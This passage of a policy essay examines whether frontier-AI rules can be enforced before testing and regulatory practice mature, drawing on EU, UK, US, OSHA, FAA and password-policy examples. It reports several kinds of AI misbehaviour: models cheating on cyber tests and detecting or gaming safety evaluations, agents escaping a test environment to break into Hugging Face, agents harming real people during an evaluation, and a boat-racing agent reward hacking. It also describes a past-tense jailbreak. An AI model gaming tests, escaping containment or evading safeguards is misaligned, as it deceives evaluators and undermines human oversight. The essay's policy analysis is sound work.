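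None of these practices passes all four tests. Nobody has measured whether incident reports or whistleblowers make an AI catastrophe less likely, and Bengio and colleagues judged it too early to say how the new reporting laws will affect actual risks. The case for enforcing these practices anyway is that they mostly produce information, little is lost if they turn out to be useless, and lawyers and security engineers already know how to check them. A practice can therefore be ready for enforcement before it is mature, provided the legal requirement is modest enough.

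### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Cyber capability is the easiest of the catastrophic risks to test. An evaluator can set up a practice network, tell the model to break in, and see whether it succeeds. The results are consistent enough to compare models over time. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

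But a consistent score may not measure what it appears to measure. All five frontier models that the institute checked for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, so a high score may partly reflect skill at exploiting the test (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute is also still learning how to run such tests safely. In one cyber evaluation, it gave AI agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the work (AI Security Institute, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). Since one of the world's most experienced public testers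 was redesigning its methods this autumn, a testing method written into law last year would probably have been the wrong one.

A more basic problem with biological tests is that nobody can ethically measure the outcome that matters. An evaluator can ask a model questions about virology, or test whether it helps novices plan laboratory work, but cannot let the novices build a weapon to see whether the plan works. In 2025 several companies still could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they took the sensible precaution of releasing the models with extra safeguards.

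Bengio and colleagues describe a general gap between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a regulator who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed the change.

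The AI Security Institute also found, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that models often suspect they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) described a rapid rise in this awareness among Chinese models.

Even with a perfect capability test, a regulator would also need to test safeguards, because developers rely on them when they release dangerous models. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though Bengio and colleagues still called the success rate relatively high. In some cases an attacker could get past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Developers look for such weaknesses by red teaming, but the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use. Two competent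 teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and researchers have questioned whether red teaming gives reproducible results.

### Risks that nobody can yet measure

Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals both cover two further risks. One is loss of control, where a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. The other is automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. Khan found that neither risk has an accepted measure. She and OpenAI both treated measuring self-improvement as work that the federal testing office, CAISI, would still have to do, and she warned that a duty to track something undefined cannot bind anyone.

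Part of the difficulty with automated research is choosing what to count. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. That share is easy to count, but it does not measure how much faster the research is going, let alone how fast would be too fast.

Tests for loss of control are less informative if the model recognises them, and it may. A cyber test can still reveal a lot in that case, since a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can. But a test of whether a model obeys its developers when unobserved only works if the model doesn't detect that it is being observed. If it behaves well because it detects signs of a test, the evaluator learns very little about what it would do elsewhere. Developers can instead monitor models in use, often by having a second AI review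 the first one's actions and written reasoning. However, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of these techniques as new, with poorly understood limits.

There are also few people to do the checking. According to Khan, OpenAI's requirement for yearly outside audits depends on a pool of qualified auditors that barely exists and will take years to build. She suggested the government could do the assessments itself, because private assessors make sense when there are too many companies for officials to handle, and there are only about five frontier developers. This would take fewer people, but they would still lack agreed methods for assessing the hardest risks.

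### How one commitment changed

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows how hard it is to settle safeguards in advance. Its central commitment was to sort models by level of danger and meet a fixed standard of protection at each level. In version 2.2, which Bengio and colleagues compared with other companies' frameworks, level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse and required stricter security or deployment standards. Levels 4 and above were "not yet defined", so the company had set out what it would do about its existing models but not about the more dangerous ones it expected to build.

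By June 2026, Amodei had concluded that fixed lists of requirements tend to go wrong. He wrote that this had happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary frameworks. Requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. The framework that Anthropic recommended to governments that month relies less on fixed levels. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, explaining which dangers they are tracking, what their models can do and how much risk remains after safeguards. Most of the reasoning should be public, so that an outsider could reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk.

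So the commitment moved from meeting a set standard at a given level towards continuing to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. In 2025 several other developers added sections to their frameworks on manipulation, on models with goals of their own, and on models that can copy themselves and adapt without help. A law that copied the 2024 frameworks would have left these out.

This is good evidence against writing a company's current safeguards into a statute, though the 95 percent figure reads as an illustration, since Amodei did not explain how anyone had measured it. A company may also revise a commitment because it has learned something or because the commitment has become inconvenient, and without an outside audit the public cannot easily tell which.

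### The European rules that arrived before their standards

The European Union has already enacted obligations before the technical detail was ready. The EU AI Act has rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, that are separate from its rules for frontier models. The Act states the high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Once the European Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it can presume that it complies with the law. Without an approved standard, the company has to work out for itself what the law requires.

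The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The standards were due a year earlier but slipped into 2026, as Adam Leon Smith reported in his newsletter. In October 2025 the standards bodies adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to publish them sooner, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the consultation on a draft went well, they would skip the final vote and publish the standard, leaving any criticisms raised in comments to the next version. The Commission would still have to review each standard before it had legal effect, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

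The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. The main reasons the legislators gave were delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities and arrangements for checking whether systems comply, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

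The Commission first proposed that the rules start as soon as the standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The final law fixed the dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the standards may again not be ready in time.

American legislators could make a worse version of this mistake. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state laws on the same frontier risks. Khan warned that if Congress cancelled the state laws first and CAISI took years to develop its methods, neither system would protect anyone in the meantime. Congress would be removing laws that already work, whereas Europe's delay prolonged an existing gap because its high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply.

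The European delay is weaker evidence against regulating frontier models than it may seem. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the Omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in place. Those duties have no harmonised standard either, but developers could follow the code of practice in the meantime. More than two dozen companies had signed it by December 2025.

The Omnibus postponed the older rules but also introduced a ban. Companies may not market AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the systems have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Legislators explained that safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the abuse or sufficiently reduce it. The harm was already obvious and widespread, and legislators evidently thought this justified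 acting without waiting for a technical standard for judging adequacy.

### Whether a clear risk can stand in for a mature practice

Amodei made a similar argument about frontier models in June 2026. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control, but not exactly what form the risks would take, how best to test for and reduce them, or how they would play out in practice. A law written then could easily have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws to gather evidence for more precise rules later.

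"However, now the risks are clearly here", he continued, arguing that it was time for binding regulation. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how seriously frontier models could threaten the computer security of banks, critical infrastructure and other systems. He compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test each model for cyber, biological, loss-of-control and automated-research risks, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

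This is a large change from July 2024, when Anthropic opposed most enforcement before harm occurs, though not quite a contradiction, since Amodei had always presented transparency as a first step. The new evidence mainly removes the uncertainties he listed about what the risks look like, and mainly for cyberattacks. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". He says much less about whether anyone has learned to test for and reduce these risks. Anthropic's framework, published alongside his essay, calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young". Nearly two years earlier, the company had guessed that practices might be ready for firmer rules in two to three years.

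Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would do $500 billion of damage. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the expected loss is $5 billion a year, and the safeguard is worth its cost only if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. If new evidence raises the chance to 4 percent, the expected loss is $20 billion, and removing a twentieth is enough. A greater danger therefore justifies requiring safeguards that are less certain to work. But the size of the danger is not evidence of whether a given safeguard removes a twentieth of the risk or none of it. If the safeguard makes matters worse, for example by taking staff away from a more serious problem, a greater danger increases the expected damage from requiring it.

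Amodei replies, reasonably, that blocking a release does not require a mature safeguard. If tests show that a model gives real help to people attacking hospitals, a regulator can block it without knowing which filter would make it safe, and leave the company to find one. On this view, the regulator needs a reliable way to recognise danger, but the science of preventing it can mature later.

The objection is that recognising danger in a particular model is also an immature practice. Even if everyone agrees that frontier models could cause a catastrophe, a regulator has to judge a specific model and its safeguards. Aviation regulators can judge a specific aircraft because the industry has measurable reliability thresholds. Bengio and colleagues found that AI safety frameworks typically have no such numerical thresholds, and that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that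 a risk is acceptable before release. Where tests are informative, as they partly are for cyberattacks, a clear risk may justify letting a regulator block a model. Where no accepted test exists, as with loss of control, the regulator cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one, so it would have to approve them all, block them all or guess.

Anthropic partly concedes this in its framework, which ties any move beyond lighter enforcement to the progress of models and independent evaluators. The company wants to start now because the risk is clearer, but how far it wants the government to go still depends on the state of the science. The dilemma it described in 2024 therefore remains, because a model could become capable of escaping its developer's control before anyone has a test for that ability.

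## Whether a regulator that has never built a frontier model can judge one

An agency can't use even a good test unless it has staff who can run it. Anthropic objected in 2024 that California's proposed agency would have no first-hand experience of developing frontier models. That was true, and it is true of every other regulator. But most restaurant inspectors have never run a kitchen either, and they can still check one. They carry a thermometer, know at what temperature chicken is safe, and can often tell whether the staff filled in the cleaning log daily or all at once.

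Overseeing a frontier developer involves three kinds of knowledge. Building knowledge covers how to train a model, how to change its behaviour and what tends to go wrong in the process. Testing knowledge covers how to find out what a finished model can do and how easily its safeguards fail. Management knowledge covers how to tell whether an organisation handles danger well, for instance whether staff report problems and whether anyone with authority acts on the reports. Bank examiners and factory inspectors have a lot of management knowledge, and few of them got it by running a bank or a factory.

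The six enforcement powers require different amounts of these. The table splits the power to block a release in two because the amounts required depend heavily on the grounds for blocking.

| Power | Building | Testing | Management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Little | Some | Some |
| Punish false statements | Little | Some, if they concern test results | Little |
| Require a plan and adherence | Little | Some | A lot |
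| Judge adequacy | Some | A lot | A lot |
| Block a release for a missing report | None | None | Little |
| Block a release as too dangerous | Some | A lot | Some |
| Restrict a released model | Some | A lot, unless incidents have shown the danger | Some |

Experience building models helps most with judging whether safeguards are adequate. An official deciding whether the hypothetical company Alder should have had a better filter has to know whether one was available, what it would have cost and how many harmless biology questions it would have refused. People who have trained models know this best. They are also better at getting a model to show what it can do. A model may fail a test because the tester prompted it badly, and a little extra training can bring out an ability that prompting missed. A regulator without this skill will tend to think models are safer than they are.

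Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, argued in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* that even setting a computing threshold takes people who understand "the ins-and-outs of model training and deployment". But Anthropic was talking about an agency rather than its staff, and an agency that has never built a model can employ people who have. The UK's AI Security Institute has never built a frontier model, but it hired Geoffrey Irving from DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI, and it caught all five of the models it checked cheating on cyber tasks.

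A regulator does not need to have built a frontier model to judge one. A weaker and much more plausible claim is that a new agency will probably open without enough people who understand such models.

### The European Union's first months of enforcement

When the European Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the unit that evaluates the most advanced ones had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity. The whole AI Office had more than 140 (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

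Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, probably the 38 additional people that McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the two units needed at least 200. Lawfare reported that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

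If the 36 people worked only on five frontier developers, about seven would cover each company. They could read a company's reports carefully and ask good questions, but they could hardly repeat its tests on every new model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced outside help from a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024, more than a year and a half earlier.

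Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Virkkunen in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public is using it. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

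These questions suit a young regulator because they mostly require management knowledge. An official does not have to know how to train a model to notice that a company gave its outside evaluators two days or never replied to their recommendations.

These questions were already urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and reminded developers that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

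According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Voss said that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast developments and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The newsletter also summarised a *New York Times* investigation, which found that a shortage of staff and money had held back enforcement and that the AI Office was still building its technical expertise. The investigation also found a legal obstacle that a larger staff would not have removed. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear how far the Commission could act over the Hugging Face break-in.

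In November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Three civil society groups, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged it in an open letter to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to the summary by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

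This is not slow by the Commission's past standards. It began enforcing the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms, in 2023 and opened a case against X within months, but fined nobody in the first year. Lawfare argued that the early investigations still led platforms to take the law more seriously. But the team behind them was larger and had years of practice in competition cases. Frontier models also change faster than social networks, so a two-year investigation may end with a finding about a model few people still use.

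### Pay, and what Britain did differently

The EU AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. Technical staff at the top AI companies could easily earn $1 million or more. The office can also hire only EU citizens, faces pressure to balance nationalities, and takes months to make an offer, so some candidates accept other jobs first. It has still attracted good people, including a recruit from Google and a researcher from Oxford and the RAND Corporation.

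Britain started its institute in 2023 with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's budget of €46.5 million. By August 2025 the institute had about 250 staff, some 90 of them in technical roles. It can pay above the usual civil service rates and accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

This is good evidence that a government can build real expertise in testing within about two years if it relaxes its hiring rules. It is weaker evidence that a regulator could do the same, because the institute had no frontier AI law to enforce. Researchers may prefer a job that is mostly research, and companies may cooperate more readily with a body that cannot fine them.

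Persuading a legislature to pay some officials several times what it pays a judge is probably harder than finding the money for their salaries. If an agency hired 100 specialists at $500,000 each, the salaries would come to $50 million a year. If five developers shared the bill equally, each would pay $10 million, or 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion. New York already charges developers for the cost of its new office.

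### The American centre and the states

CAISI is the federal office that OpenAI wants to make responsible for testing frontier models. Its director resigned in July after three months, and the head of its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about its independence. In June, a House committee had voted to advance a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

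The federal government intervened before the centre had matured. In June it effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and it asked OpenAI to delay releasing GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, called this a de facto licensing scheme. An inexperienced government may therefore block models even without a statute giving it that power, in which case there are fewer limits on how it decides.

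Despite these troubles, the federal government has advantages that no state can match. It has classified intelligence about who is trying to build weapons, scientists who design and study them, and secure computers on which to test a model's answers. In 2025, for example, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, announced that they had developed a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. The government's specialists knew which answers would help someone build a bomb, which a private company cannot easily find out. They did not need to know how to train a language model to help with the filter.

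Khan warned that these assets are harder to use than they sound. Evaluators would need security clearances, and agencies do not yet have workable arrangements for sharing secret data. She thought getting the intelligence to the evaluators might be much harder than gathering it. The government also lacks things developers have, including their testing methods and much of their talent.

A state can draw on outside expertise to make up for some of what it lacks. California's SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it takes national and international standards into account, and lets the state accept compliance with suitable federal rules on incident reporting. A small state office can also compare a company's tests with published federal guidance instead of writing its own. This only works while the federal government publishes material that states can use, so CAISI's silence matters for California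 and New York as well as at the federal level.

New York's office will start administering its law on 1 January 2027, so nobody can judge its work yet. Its parent, the Department of Financial Services, has relevant experience. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to assess their own cybersecurity risks, put a named person in charge and report serious incidents. The new office can therefore draw on plenty of knowledge about how companies manage risk, but it will probably have little expertise of its own in testing AI models. That is reasonably well suited to its powers over registration and reporting, but would be poorly suited to deciding whether Alder's filter was good enough, if legislators later gave the office that task.

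### Practitioners inside the regulator

Britain faced a similar shortage of knowledge when it began to regulate fertility treatment. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978. By 1990, when Parliament created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, most IVF attempts still failed and people disagreed fiercely about research on embryos. Parliament nevertheless gave the authority strong powers and made it a crime to create an embryo outside the body without a licence.

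Parliament got the expertise by putting practitioners on the authority, but it limited their numbers. The chair and deputy chair could not be doctors or people involved in fertility treatment or research. Those groups had to make up at least a third, but less than half, of the other members. Practitioners could therefore advise the other members on what was medically sensible without being able to outvote them.

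The arrangement let the authority revise its rules as the evidence improved. Clinics often transferred several embryos at once to raise the chance of a pregnancy, but this also led to dangerous multiple pregnancies. In 2001 the authority cut the normal maximum from three embryos to two, and it later pushed clinics towards transferring one. Having experts on the board did not make up for weak inspections, however. After a clinic in Leeds fertilised a woman's eggs with the wrong man's sperm, an official review in 2004 criticised the authority's inspections as well as the clinic.

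This approach is harder to copy for frontier AI. Britain had dozens of fertility clinics, so a doctor from one could help judge another. There are only about five frontier developers, and most people with recent knowledge of how to build frontier models work for one of them or used to. Many also own shares in that company. If they all withdrew from decisions about their own company or its direct competitors, hardly anyone with that knowledge would be left.

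Hiring them anyway creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. Even without bribery, officials may rely on a company for information, share its assumptions about what is normal, or hope to work there one day. Khan saw a similar danger in OpenAI's wish for an "adaptive" evaluator that develops its methods with the companies it tests, because a body that keeps revising its standards stays open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. She recommended that the agency publish proposed changes, take comments from anyone and give reasons, as American agencies normally must when they write binding rules.

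An agency can also require new staff to sell their shares in AI developers and ban them from working for one for a year or two after they leave. But each condition makes the job less attractive to people who would already be taking a large pay cut. When a legislature decides how strict to make these conditions, it has to weigh the risk of capture against the risk of inexperienced officials.

### Boeing's employees as inspectors

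A regulator can avoid the hiring problem by letting a company's own employees do some of the inspecting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has never built an airliner, has long done this. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA had authorised about 1,500 Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing first told the FAA that the software would move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change.

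The US House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, long enough for the result to be catastrophic. Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure in their work.

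These employees had the first-hand experience that Anthropic thought an AI agency would lack. Their experience did not prevent the crashes, because they worked for the company whose aircraft they were checking and important facts never reached the officials who could have acted on them. Officials still need enough expertise to recognise which changes matter and to insist on seeing the evidence. After the crashes, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and banned companies from interfering with their work.

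Aviation also had decades of data and settled methods for estimating how often a part will fail. An AI company's safety team would face the same commercial pressure with much less agreement about what counts as passing. Current AI laws depend heavily on developers' own tests, without giving a regulator any say over which employees run them.

### Who should test five companies

Governments could instead license private evaluators, as they license the accountants who audit companies. A private firm can pay market salaries, and several firms can try different methods. A government can withdraw a firm's licence for poor work without shutting down the whole system.

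This works less well when there are only five customers. Suppose five evaluators each test one developer. An evaluator that reports bad news may lose its only client, which would discourage the others from reporting bad news. Anthropic's proposal to have the agency assign evaluators at random would reduce this pressure, but it would not increase the number of qualified evaluators. The market would also have to pay for five sets of secure computers and five teams of weapons specialists, when one well-equipped team could do most of the work.

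This supports Khan's suggestion that the government do the assessments itself, which she thought could be faster and more independent. A government team could also run the same test on every company's models and spot unusual results, which a firm with only one client could not do. ARI reached a similar conclusion because independent private assurance does not yet exist. It wants the government to provide assurance first and gradually hand the work over to approved firms if a healthy market develops, with the government keeping the authority to step in.

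The public and private routes already overlap. In October 2026 Scale, a private AI company, published a test called DualChem to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. It did so through a partnership with the federal centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, which develops its own AI models, had bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. If an agency used DualChem to decide whether to block a model from Meta or one of its rivals, the losing side would have obvious grounds to question Scale's independence, even if the test is sound.

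A single government evaluator has its own weakness, because everyone depends on it. A president who dislikes its findings can replace its director or stop it from publishing. It may also have to pause testing for good reasons, as the UK's institute did with its riskiest cyber evaluations after AI agents had acted against real people. A country with no other evaluator would then have no such tests until the work resumed, and under the deadline that OpenAI proposed for CAISI, developers could release their models in the meantime.

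## How early rules can entrench bad practice

An inexperienced agency will make mistakes, and Anthropic worried in 2024 that they would last. Entrenchment can begin with a sensible rule. In a hypothetical case, officials want to stop the company Alder's model from helping terrorists. They can't measure that directly, so they measure refusals instead, and require every filter to refuse at least 95 percent of a standard set of 1,000 dangerous requests. Alder's filter refuses 97 percent and passes.

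Over the next two years, Alder hires six people to run the test and signs a contract with an auditor who certifies the score. Its insurer and its hospital customers start asking for the certificate too. Then Alder's engineers find that they can catch more attackers by watching how each account behaves over several weeks, which exposes people who hide a dangerous question among many innocent ones. This method works best with a looser filter, because an early refusal prompts an attacker to open a new account. In Alder's trials, 20 out of 100 determined attackers beat the old system and only 5 beat the new one. But the looser filter refuses only 90 percent of the standard requests, so Alder would break the law by switching. If anything then went wrong, a court would hear that Alder had deliberately weakened its filter.

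Meanwhile the score becomes a worse measure of safety each year. Someone leaks the 1,000 requests, developers train their filters on them, and every company scores 99 percent while attackers use requests that aren't on the list. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that safety metrics generally degrade like this once people optimise for them, and that a replacement test will degrade too. The agency can change its rule, but first it has to publish a proposal, answer comments and perhaps defend the change in court. The auditor objects because it would lose its contract. A large developer also objects, because it has already paid to comply and is happy for start-ups to have to pay too.

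In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a legal rule relies on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what legislators care about, and the proxy fails. The term comes from AI research. In one example from 2016, OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points instead of finishing the race. The system learned to drive in circles collecting bonuses, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire.

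Almost every workable rule uses a proxy. A 55-mile-per-hour speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. A proxy for a new technology, however, can go wrong quickly. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it.

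American export controls on supercomputers worked at first but later became ineffective. In 1991 they covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s, anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could restrict access to that much computing power. The government kept using this measure of performance until 2006.

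California's threshold for frontier models, 10^26 training operations, could also become outdated. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model with the same ability as one that takes 10^26 operations now will take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the threshold, and the law would not cover it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) therefore advises legislators to use technical proxies sparingly and to compare them with the alternatives. An outdated threshold leaves some dangerous models outside the law, whereas Alder's outdated filter rule forces a company the law does cover to keep the worse safeguard.

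A company's own early rules can also misdirect effort. Under Anthropic's voluntary framework, minor requirements were at risk of taking up 95 percent of the compliance work, by Amodei's rough estimate. But he added that a voluntary framework is much easier to change than a law.

### Workplace standards that the government copied in a hurry

When Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, it let the agency adopt existing federal standards and industry consensus standards for two years without the usual rulemaking process, so that workers would have some protection at once. OSHA adopted more than 4,000 general industry standards in its first year. Private bodies had written many of these as advice, and a good number had little to do with safety. In 1978 OSHA revoked 928 provisions, roughly a tenth of the wording of its standards, according to a later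 account by the Secretary of Labor at the time (Marshall (1981), in *The Labor Department in The Carter Administration*).

According to a 1978 critique in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, OSHA also used up the political momentum and staff energy that a new agency usually starts with. Both went into a code that it then had to scrap and rewrite.

Many of the provisions OSHA adopted said that an employer "should" do something. OSHA tried to enforce them, but most courts held that they were still only advice. The agency then tried the general duty clause, which requires employers to protect workers from recognised hazards even where no specific rule exists. The commission that hears OSHA cases ruled that OSHA could not use the clause against a hazard covered by a "should" provision. An employer could therefore ignore the advice and also escape the general duty, so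 workers had less protection than if OSHA had never adopted the advice.

OSHA proposed revoking 194 provisions, nearly all of them advisory, and revoked 153 (OSHA, *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards*, 1984). Of 58 public comments, 22 supported the plan and 18 opposed it. The opponents included an oil company and the steelworkers' union, and most of them wanted OSHA to turn the advice into binding rules first. They were worried about safety, so people who resist revising a rule don't always profit from keeping it.

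Limits on chemicals in workplace air have proved much harder to change. OSHA took about 400 of them from a list that an association of industrial hygienists published in 1968. They mostly guard against immediate effects, such as poisoning, and don't reflect later research on illnesses that develop over years at lower doses. According to OSHA's *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (2014), the agency tried to fix this in 1989 by lowering the limits for 212 chemicals and adding limits for 164 more, which it expected to prevent 683 deaths a year.

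Some industry groups sued because they thought the evidence was too weak, and unions sued because they thought several limits were too lenient. Together they challenged only 23 of the 428 limits, but in 1992 a federal appeals court struck down all 428. It held that OSHA had to explain the risk from each chemical and show that each industry could afford to comply. OSHA had needed no such evidence to adopt the old limits in 1971. In 1995 the agency tried again with a list of 60 chemicals, which it cut to 20 and then to 7. After several years of analysis it issued no new limits, partly because workers' exposure to some of the chemicals had already fallen.

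OSHA now says that many of its limits are "outdated and inadequate", and that it has issued full standards with new limits for only 16 substances since 1970 (OSHA). Between 1981 and 2010, OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a standard, and 19 years in one case, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. GAO blamed growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and demanding courts. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), a group of investigative journalists, also found decades of concerted efforts to delay improvements and weaken the agency. Business was not uniformly opposed, though, as the US Chamber of Commerce supported updating the limits in 2011.

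OSHA's trivial provisions came from copying detailed instructions without checking them, and the old exposure limits survive because Congress and the courts made it much harder to improve a limit than it had been to adopt one. Early enforcement explains little of either problem. If OSHA had waited until 1980 to enforce the 1968 limits, they would have been just as hard to replace.

The harm from an entrenched rule also depends on what would have happened without it. Workers in 1971 were probably better off with limits from 1968 than with none, but because those limits became entrenched, they missed out on better protection they could have had later. An exposure limit sets only a minimum standard, so a factory may keep its air cleaner than the law requires, and many large companies do. Alder's filter rule is worse because the company can't adopt the better safeguard without breaking the law.

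### Password advice that auditors turned into a rule

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wrote an eight-page appendix on passwords. It recommended mixing letters, numbers and special characters, and changing passwords every 90 days. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr had looked for data to base his advice on, found none, and was under pressure to finish. Most private companies had no legal duty to follow the appendix, but many did. People who had to change a password often just altered the old one slightly, which made the new one easy for an attacker to guess. Burr came to regret much of what he had written. "It just drives people bananas," he said in an interview reported by Reilly (2017) in *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong*.

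NIST rewrote its guidance in June 2017, 14 years after the original, but by then the advice had spread to places NIST did not control. Microsoft's recommended security settings for Windows, which auditors use as a checklist, included making passwords expire after 60 days. Microsoft dropped this recommendation in 2019. It explained that a company with advanced protections might sensibly let passwords last a year or never expire, but would then lose marks in an audit and might have to go back to 60 days (Microsoft's *Security baseline (FINAL) for Windows 10 v1903 and Windows Server v1903*). Microsoft did not recommend a new number because auditors would have enforced that one too.

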